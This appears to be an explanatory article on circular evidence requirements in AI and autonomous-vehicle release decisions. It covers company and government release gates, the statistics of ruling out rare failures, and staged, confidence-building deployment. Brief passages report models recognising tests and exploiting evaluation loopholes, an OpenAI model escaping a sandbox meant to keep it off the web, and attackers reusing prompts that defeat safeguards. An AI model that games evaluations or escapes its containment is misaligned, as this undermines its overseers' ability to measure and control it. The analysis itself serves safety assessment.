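# Circular Requirements in AI Safety Certification and Release Decisions

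## How release gates work and when their requirements become circular

A requirement for permission is circular when an applicant can meet it only by doing what the permission is for. A simple example is a job open only to people who have already held it. In AI safety, the problem arises wherever a developer must show that a system is safe before anyone may use it, although much of the evidence about its safety comes from use. Self-driving cars are the familiar example, because only public roads yield enough miles to show how rarely the cars crash. Tests for dangerous capabilities raise a related problem, because it is hard to trust such a test until some model has the capability.

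These requirements take effect at release gates, which are decision points that an AI system must pass before its developer trains it further, uses it inside the company (internal deployment) or offers it to outsiders. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, closed the last of these gates in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was ready to extend a six-week delay to the company's latest frontier model "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The "we" is Anthropic, which set the gate itself and also judges when the evidence is good enough to open it.

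The evidence used at a gate comes from both before and after real use begins. A pre-deployment evaluation is any test done before real use, such as exam questions, simulated tasks, or attempts by hired attackers to make the system misbehave. One important type, the dangerous-capability evaluation, tests whether a model could carry out a harmful task such as a cyberattack, or give serious help with one. Deployment evidence is data on how a system behaves once people use it for their own purposes, such as accident reports and logs of attempted misuse. Test results often predict behavior in real use poorly. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives two reasons: models can produce inflated test results, and test environments can differ materially from the real world.

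Certification and safety cases are two ways to turn the evidence into a decision. Certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or an accredited body, that a system meets a stated safety requirement. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, adopts a definition in which an independent body finds that the system "has successfully met some pre-established criteria". A certifier therefore needs the criteria in advance. Where the law requires certification before release, it amounts to a licence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. Whoever writes the case proposes what should count as proof, and a reviewer decides whether the argument holds.

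### Who operates the gates

Companies run most of the release gates for the general-purpose AI models they build. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing risks as their models grow more capable. Most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

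Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if it showed either that the model's capabilities were sufficiently far from the policy's danger thresholds, or that the model had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a capable model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. The first option relies on an inability argument, an argument that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to do the harm. The strength of this argument depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of changes to the policy that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, though the company thought it unlikely that the results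 had badly understated the models' capabilities.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is looser. For each threshold, it describes a "strong argument" that a developer should make. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the model. But Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and does not commit to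 following it alone, because it argues that the world could be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued.

Anthropic says it asks for arguments rather than fixed test scores because it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is an obstacle to certification, which needs criteria set in advance. The company concedes that relying on arguments means developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

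Governments test AI models extensively but, at least in the United States, do little to control which ones are released. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Its tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence.

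Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), expects that companies could still come to feel obliged to follow the arrangement. Outsiders have had trouble finding out what that would involve, because officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Meanwhile, the heads of five technology companies and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists its main requests: internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas, a dedicated team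 to run them, an external auditor to check them and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

Product law gives release gates legal force, but for particular uses more than for general-purpose models. In the European Union, authorities must approve a type of vehicle before its maker may sell it, while American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have to complete a conformity assessment before putting such a system on the market. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters like risk management, data quality and human oversight, and for many systems the provider performs it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new models when they release them, but they don't have to wait for the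 state's approval. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance well beyond California. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to go further, with mandatory risk assessment, auditing and limits on the pace of development.

### The loop and its three kinds

A requirement becomes circular in four steps:

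1. Permission requires evidence.
2. The evidence comes only from a certain activity.
3. The activity requires permission.
4. So nothing can start.

This argument depends heavily on the word "only" in the second step, which people who complain of a loop often assert without checking. It also depends on an unstated rule that release is forbidden without permission. A voluntary test before release cannot create this loop, because a developer who lacks the evidence can release anyway. American federal policy on general-purpose models therefore contains hardly any legal loops at present, though a company can still build one into its own policy.

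A requirement is strictly circular when no relevant evidence can exist without permission. For example, a health authority might require a licence for a program that sorts emergency patients by urgency, accept only results from live patients in its own hospitals as evidence, and forbid any use on live patients without a licence. No developer, however careful or rich, could then get a licence.

More often, some evidence is available beforehand, but far too little. Suppose a city will allow delivery robots on its pavements once the maker shows that they injure someone no more than once in ten million street crossings. The maker tests its robots in a closed yard with mock streets, where they make 20,000 crossings a year. These tests provide legitimate evidence, but at that rate the robots would need 500 years to complete even ten million crossings. This can feel like strict circularity to the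 waiting company, but the problem is insufficient evidence. Tests in the yard will still reveal a robot that fails often, and the city can ask whether it needs all ten million crossings.

Evidence that takes a long time to collect can arrive after the system has been replaced. Suppose a financial regulator allows a pilot of a program that decides on loans, and wants to see how many borrowers are still paying after twelve months. The supplier releases a new version every four months, so when the figures for the first version come in, the fourth is going into service. The regulator then has plenty of good data about a program that nobody uses any more. How much of the finding applies to the new version depends on how much the supplier changed.

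Many alleged loops are of these looser kinds. In a public comment to NTIA, the nonprofit SaferAI argued that most risk assessment should happen before training starts, because general-purpose systems are costly to train and can be dangerous during training. This would be strictly circular if it required testing the finished model, which does not exist yet, but SaferAI asked for less. Before training, a developer can assess its own security, the planned size and data of the model, and the behaviour of its predecessor. The resulting information is incomplete but useful. Another comment to NTIA, from the Center for Democracy & Technology, called audits before deployment "not sufficient" because they may not fully capture how a system behaves in particular contexts afterwards. This objection concerns the amount and coverage of auditing, and does not imply that such audits are worthless.

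Strict circularity is often the easiest of the three problems to fix. It tends to come from a rule that requires evidence from one source while blocking access to that source, as in the hospital example, and an amendment can fix that. Amending a rule doesn't speed up the collection of evidence, as in the case of the robots crossing streets. When evidence is insufficient, somebody has to decide how much doubt to accept, and people may be tempted to avoid that uncomfortable decision by calling the situation logically impossible.

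### Four ways out

Each of the general remedies gives way at a different step of the loop, and each has a cost.

A regulator or company can reject the "only" in the second step by accepting substitute evidence, such as simulations, laboratory tests, records of an earlier model, or inability arguments. This evidence is less direct, because someone has to assume that the substitute resembles the real thing. For AI models, that assumption has been getting weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that models more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

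The authority can instead relax the third step by permitting a small part of the activity. For example, it might let a few vehicles drive in one district, or let a few vetted companies use a model before its public release. The 2026 executive order takes this approach, with access going first to the government and then to trusted partners. Staged access produces evidence from real deployment, but it exposes the people in the trial to a risk of unknown size. The sample is also small and may be unrepresentative, since a security firm looking for software flaws will not use a model the way a fraudster or a lonely teenager would.

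Provisional permission reverses the order in the first step by letting the developer start now and supply the evidence later, under conditions such as reporting duties, an expiry date or the threat of withdrawal. Anthropic's earlier policy had a provision of this sort. If a model turned out to need safeguards that the company could not install immediately, the company would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level until they were ready. The current policy has another, which gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has publicly analysed. Provisional permission gives up the protection of requiring evidence beforehand. It also needs an authority willing to withdraw a product that customers have come to rely on, and post-deployment monitoring, which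 is the systematic observation of a released system to detect failures and act on them. It does not work for steps that no one can undo, such as publishing a model for anyone to download.

The remaining option is to change the default when evidence is missing. The rule can allow release, either outright or with the precautions that a dangerous system would need. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took the second approach in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Anthropic did something similar in early 2026 with a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but found that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage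 by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Whether a gate blocks or permits release by default determines which mistake it risks. In a proposal quoted by NTIA, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC would make companies prove that their products are not harmful. Other commenters answered that licensing would protect large incumbents from startups, and one pointed out that it could delay even the correction of errors in products already on sale. A permissive default avoids those problems but leaves the public to discover the harms. This is one side of what policymakers call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting while exposed to harm. Anthropic's current policy makes the default depend on the competition. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will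 soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if the company loses that lead.

The word "sandbox" refers to two different things, which belong to different remedies. A technical sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a model can act without affecting real systems. It yields substitute evidence, and it protects people only while the isolation holds. In August 2026, as Deutscher notes, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had got past an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which a company may try a product under relaxed or adapted rules for a limited time. It permits a small part of the real activity, usually with conditions. A bank that tries out a loan program in a regulatory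 sandbox lends real money to real borrowers and can learn whether they repay it, which it could not learn in a technical sandbox because no money would be lent.

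## Why rare failures cannot be ruled out by testing before release

The delivery robots in the earlier example would need 500 years in a test yard because the city wants evidence about an event that should almost never happen. A short calculation gives the number of trials needed to rule out a failure of any given rarity. For the failures that matter most, that is usually far more trials than a developer can run before release.

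Suppose a system fails with the same probability, p, each time someone uses it, and a tester uses it n times without a failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the tester rules out any value of p that would make the clean record less than 5% likely, and so solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper limit on the failure probability. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, for example, the tester can rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%. To rule out a rate ten times lower, the tester needs ten times as many clean trials.

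Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe. Calculating that chance requires a prior estimate of the system's safety, which Bayesian methods combine with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use such a method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They calculate that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should give it only even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing.

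One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim. If the developer repairs the fault, the earlier trials tested a different system from the repaired one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can leave a program much less reliable than before, and that running the program for a long time again seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair.

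### What the limit assumes

The 3/n limit holds only if the trials are independent and representative of later use, and the tester notices every failure.

Trials are often less independent than they look. A tester who writes twenty versions of each of 50 questions can run 1,000 trials. But if the system handles all twenty versions of a question the same way, those trials provide only as much evidence as 50 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

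An unrepresentative sample can be worse, because it may leave out the dangerous cases. If the tests omit a situation that makes up 2% of real use, the system could fail every time in that situation and still have a perfect test record. Littlewood and Strigini therefore insist that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another.

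A tester who notices only half of the failures has to double the limit, to about 6/n. That correction works only if the tester knows what share of failures goes unnoticed and the misses are random. If the tester cannot recognise a type of failure, more trials will not reveal it.

### Counting miles

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock's report on driverless cars for the American research organisation RAND. The report starts from the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's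 test fleet of 55 cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles, which the 100 cars can drive in two months. A company can therefore learn a good deal about injuries from a test fleet.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, and only an exceptionally safe car would be likely to pass. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of finishing with none. Even a car with a tenth of the human death rate would fail about one time in four.

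Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes far more driving. Some deaths will occur, so the tester has to compare two low rates. Kalra and Paddock consider a car whose true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths on average and the car about 99. Chance typically moves a count of 99 by about ten in either direction, so the difference is only just large enough to be convincing. Even then, the test would miss the improvement one time in five. The 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive that far. If the car were only 5% better, they would have to drive 215 billion miles, which would take nearly 10,000 years.

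These figures also depend on the assumption that the human death rate is fixed and exactly known. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and a car that takes decades to test would have to be safer than future human drivers. Zhao and colleagues add that the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, although developers keep changing the software during testing.

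A larger fleet would cover the required distance sooner. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra calculates that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But putting 10,000 driverless cars on public roads is already large-scale deployment. Kalra concludes that regulators will have to find other ways of estimating safety, but that "widespread deployment will be the true test". In the terms used earlier, this is insufficient evidence rather than strict circularity.

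### The argument's origin in aviation software

Engineers faced the same problem decades earlier, when computers began to control aircraft. The usual requirement for the most critical systems in civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that this requirement is reasonable. Even if one such system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system over a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

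In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to verify a similar requirement, that a system fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. The expected time to see a single failure was more than 1.1 million years with one copy of the system running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts that would let engineers claim more reliability than their tests had shown.

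One shortcut is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its first six bugs were removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults show up early, while the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them lowers the failure rate less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

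The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Engineers could then claim very high reliability after testing each version for a feasible time. But if the versions actually fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of several AI safeguards may likewise get a combined rate that is far too low, because an unusual request that defeats one safeguard may defeat the others too.

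A good record with earlier products is also limited evidence. Under simple assumptions, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed the next time with probability 11/12, or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance of failure is far higher than one in a billion.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe three options for systems whose rare failures testing cannot rule out. Society can use them with limited confidence that they meet the requirement, do without them, or set a less demanding requirement, at least for the first years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini regard the last option as a political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence should not be stretched to justify. Strigini was no less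 critical in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), where he says that expensive analyses claiming accidents are improbable enough to authorise operation "are so often wrong".

### Thirty million conversations

Butler and Finelli allowed that engineers could test one kind of system to very high reliability. If a system rarely receives inputs in real use, and each input takes a fraction of a second to test, engineers can run centuries' worth of inputs in a short time. For a system that receives one input a month, their table gives an expected test time of 16 days. Flight software handles ten or more inputs per second, so engineers cannot shorten its testing this way.

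Language models come closer to qualifying, because each conversation can serve as a separate trial and a developer can run thousands at once. Suppose the developer wants to rule out a model that gives disastrous advice in one conversation in 10 million. Under the 3/n limit, that takes about 30 million test conversations with no disastrous advice. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still give such advice ten times a day at that rate, so the target is hardly excessive. If each test conversation takes a minute and the developer runs 10,000 at a time, the test will take about two days.

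Somebody must then judge the results. At five minutes per conversation, human graders would need 2.5 million hours, or more than 1,200 people working full time for a year. The developer would probably use another model as the grader and have people check whatever it flags. If the grader wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand, people will have 30,000 to read, which a moderate-sized team could manage. Measuring how many disasters the grader misses is much harder, because it requires a good collection of genuine disasters, and there may be hardly any examples of a rare or novel type of failure. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made huge test runs feasible, and that the doubts had moved to whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method of telling right answers from wrong ones.

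Test conversations are also an imperfect sample of real use, because before release they must come from writers, models imitating users, or replays of conversations that people had with an older model. If evaluation awareness leads the new model to behave better in them, the 30 million results will underestimate its failure rate after release. Attackers also make the calculation unreliable, because their attempts are not independent trials. Someone who finds a wording that gets past the safeguards will use it again and may publish it, so a failure that was extremely rare among test conversations can become common within a day.

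Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, raise a broader objection to testing AI the way regulators test cars. An American crash test at 35 miles per hour also provides evidence about collisions at lower speeds, because physics connects a car's speed to the force of impact. No comparable theory connects a deep-learning model's answers in a test to its answers elsewhere. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy for children with safe and dangerous requests. By accident, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that refuses only requests containing "help" will pass, and will then answer a child who asks for "instructions for building a bomb". Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently know whether a set of test questions, however large, indicates how a model will behave in future.

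That conclusion is too strong for one kind of test. If the regulator could draw test requests at random from those that children will actually make, the 3/n limit would hold without any theory of how the toy works. Requests for bomb instructions that lack the word "help" would appear in the sample about as often as in real use. A causal theory lets testers learn about many mild cases from a few severe ones, as with crash tests. Without such a theory, the regulator needs a representative sample of future use, which is very hard to get before anyone has used the toy. Deep learning worsens a difficulty that Littlewood and Strigini had already described in conventional software. Engineers can overload a mechanical part and then trust it under normal loads, but software usually fails because of particular combinations of events and has no obvious equivalent of a heavier load.

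### How the driving case turned out

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock called for. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer crashes that caused an injury, or 82% fewer, than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

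The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and also found fewer crashes. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the sort that people normally report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

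The evidence on injuries is strong, because Waymo has driven about 70 times the 3.9 million miles that the simplest test requires for injuries, and the difference from human drivers is large. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's analysis shows 95% fewer crashes with "serious injury or worse", which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. This category includes serious injuries, so the 95% does not measure the reduction in deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the distance would be just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's simplest test requires for deaths. The national rate is also a poor comparison, because it includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's analysis covers city streets.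 A large fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, but this inference depends on the two having similar causes.

The comparison has other limits. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, and Waymo says that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects to the standard in its headline. Comparing Waymo with sober drivers would be difficult because nobody records how many miles sober people drive. The results also do not apply to other companies' cars. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not disclose their driverless mileage, and the law does not require them to.

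All of this evidence came from deployment. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, long before it had driven enough miles to draw any conclusions about deaths. It then expanded, including in California, where the state issues permits in stages. Waymo says that it uses a safety case to judge whether its software is ready before release, and it describes the crash statistics as "retrospective validation". The good record therefore gives some support to Waymo's initial judgement. It cannot show that the evidence available in 2020 was sufficient, because a company with a weaker safety case might also have had a good record by luck.

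### The cost of waiting

Delay can also do harm if the new system would have been safer than what people already use. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Kalra and her colleague David Groves that estimates this harm. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of all miles driven. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which reach the market only in 2040. People adopt them faster, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Introducing the cars earlier saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them.

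The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve by driving on public roads. If developers could improve them nearly as fast through simulation and supervised tests, waiting would do less harm. Kalra also warns that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and thinks the right time for release is "probably somewhere in between" the two scenarios. RAND discloses that her husband was a co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and says this did not influence the work. Early crashes may also kill pedestrians who never agreed to take part, and lives saved decades later do not compensate them.

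More fundamentally, the model assumes that the cars' safety is known. Kalra acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell whether a particular car has reached a chosen threshold. Showing that a car's death rate is 10% below the human rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula in her report with Paddock. A regulator who followed the advice to admit such cars could not tell them beforehand from cars that were 10% more dangerous. The case for early release is therefore stronger when the new system seems much safer than the old one, or when regulators can start small and stop quickly if they are wrong.

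The argument also relies on mistakes being small enough to learn from. A crash usually kills a few people at most, and engineers can study it and change the software before the next one. An AI model that helped someone start an epidemic could do more harm in one failure than many years of successful use could make up for.

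## Building confidence through limited use

A developer who cannot show that a system is safe enough for a million users may still be able to show that it is safe enough for a hundred. If the hundred come to no harm, that supports a larger trial, which may then support an even larger one. Engineers often introduce new machines this way, mostly by intuition. It is difficult to work out how much more use a clean record justifies. The 3/n limit is only part of the answer because it concerns the failure rate. An official deciding whether to allow another year of operation needs to know the chance of getting through that year without an accident.

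That chance depends partly on how good the system looked before anyone used it. Bayesian methods normally require the assessor to express such prior beliefs as a complete distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Assessors rarely have evidence for that much detail, and when the record contains few failures or none, the details they invent can determine the result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to avoid this, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the system has no dangerous fault, and uses the distribution that fits those beliefs but gives the least favourable result. Anyone who shares the stated beliefs can rely on that result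 as a minimum.

### A worked example

Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that a system never fails, and has no idea how often it fails otherwise. The system then completes n trials without a failure. Let x be the chance that a flawed system gets through a single trial safely. If the trials are independent, the chance of surviving m more is at least the minimum, over all x from 0 to 1, of:

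[θ + (1 − θ)x^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)x^n]

The denominator is the chance of n clean trials, and the numerator is the chance of n + m. Their ratio is the chance that a system with n clean trials will have m more. Taking the minimum over x means assuming the kind of flaw that makes this chance lowest. A system that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails extremely rarely will probably survive the next m trials too, so the worst flaw is one rare enough not to have appeared yet but common enough to appear soon.

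When m equals n, the minimum is 2√θ / (1 + √θ), which is about 0.974 for θ = 0.9 and 0.83 for θ = 0.5. The first figure would arise if, out of 1,000 systems, 900 were perfect and 100 had the worst kind of flaw. About 49 of the flawed systems would pass the first n trials, and about 24 of those would pass the next n. In total, 949 systems would pass the first round and 924 of them would pass the second, which is 97.4%. If n is 1,000, the worst kind of flaw causes a failure about once in 1,400 trials.

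If θ, the assessor's initial confidence that the system is sound, is zero, then the guarantee is also zero, no matter how long the system has run without failure. The assessor can always imagine a flaw that is just about to appear.

### Enlarging a fleet

Suppose a company runs ten cars for a month, then twenty, then forty. In the second month, the cars drive twice as far as in the first. With θ = 0.9, the formula guarantees at least a 96% chance of no failures that month. As the fleet keeps doubling, each month's driving gets closer to the total for all earlier months, and the guarantee rises towards 97.4%. With θ = 0.5, it starts at 75% and rises towards 83%.

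The total risk over ten stages with a 2.6% risk each cannot exceed 10%, because the assessor is 90% sure that the cars never fail. Adding the stage risks gives about one in four, which is too high because the calculation for each stage assumes a different worst flaw, and the cars cannot have all of them at once.

The guarantee is weakest in the first month. With no record yet, the assessor can promise only a probability of θ, or 90%, of avoiding a failure.

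In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) apply this method to growing fleets and call the process "confidence bootstrapping". They start from the risk that a decision maker will accept and calculate how much further operation the clean record supports, which they call the confidence horizon. The table gives some of their calculated values of θ.

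| Future use as a multiple of past use | θ needed for a 90% chance of no accident | θ needed for a 95% chance | θ needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In the bottom row, the assessor needs almost as much confidence before the trial as the decision maker wants after it. A small trial therefore adds very little to the case for use at a hundred times the scale.

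A larger fleet also reaches the horizon sooner. In one example, five vehicles built for a restricted site, such as a mine, operate for two years without an accident. With θ = 0.92 and a target of 95%, that record supports five times as much further operation, or ten more years for the same five vehicles. If the maker adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about fifteen months. A regulator could use this calculation to limit a fleet's growth so that the evidence always covers the time needed for the next review.

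The method no longer works after an accident, because a single one disproves the belief that the system never fails. Bishop and colleagues think losing that confidence is reasonable early on. If a car is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, one in the first 100,000 is alarming. But a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents too. Ordinary statistics work much later, when there are enough accidents to count. Bishop and colleagues say their method is still inadequate for the years in between.

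### Where the first confidence comes from

A high value of θ may be plausible for a vehicle in a mine, because its safety could depend on a simple subsystem that detects obstacles and brakes, and engineers might verify that subsystem thoroughly. But it is not plausible that a car on public roads never makes a dangerous mistake. Bishop and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker belief, that the failure rate is too low to matter over the period in question.

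In the paper's example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a car will have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident during testing. A record with no accidents then supports three times as much further driving. The company can run one car for a month, three cars the next month and nine the month after. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, the approximation is good for about the first 100 car-months, after which even the low failure rate starts to matter.

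The 80% must come from something other than use of the car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests looking at earlier systems that engineers verified in a similar way and judged free of safety faults. The share of those systems that turned out to be free of such faults gives a starting value, which the assessor should lower to allow for doubts about the data. Simulated driving without failures can then raise it.

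Past verification has missed some very large faults. Bishop and colleagues mention that the Space Shuttle's early software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Few self-driving systems also have long records to compare. Zhao and colleagues wrote in their 2019 paper that justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety people want from such cars was an unsolved problem.

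The required mileage depends heavily on this number. Suppose an assessor wants to be 95% confident that a car's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, it has to drive 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the requirement rises to 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior belief, gives 275 million. Limited use therefore reduces the amount of evidence needed before release, though some is still required, and allows evidence that engineers can gather without putting a car on the road.

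Clean trials can also mislead if they are not independent. A car that is not very reliable may keep a clean record through a long run of easy conditions, such as a dry summer. Salako and Zhao (2022) extend the worst-case method to cover this possibility in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They find that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence. Further success eventually lowers confidence in the system, because easy conditions become a better explanation of the record than reliability.

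### Positive Trust Balance

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner of the firm Edge Case Research propose a broader approach for self-driving cars. They call the loop between deployment and evidence of safety a "cyclic dependency". They would lower the standard of proof for release, so that a company must have good reason to expect the car to be safe enough, even if the margin of error includes unacceptable outcomes. After release, the company would have to use data from the road to reduce the uncertainty.

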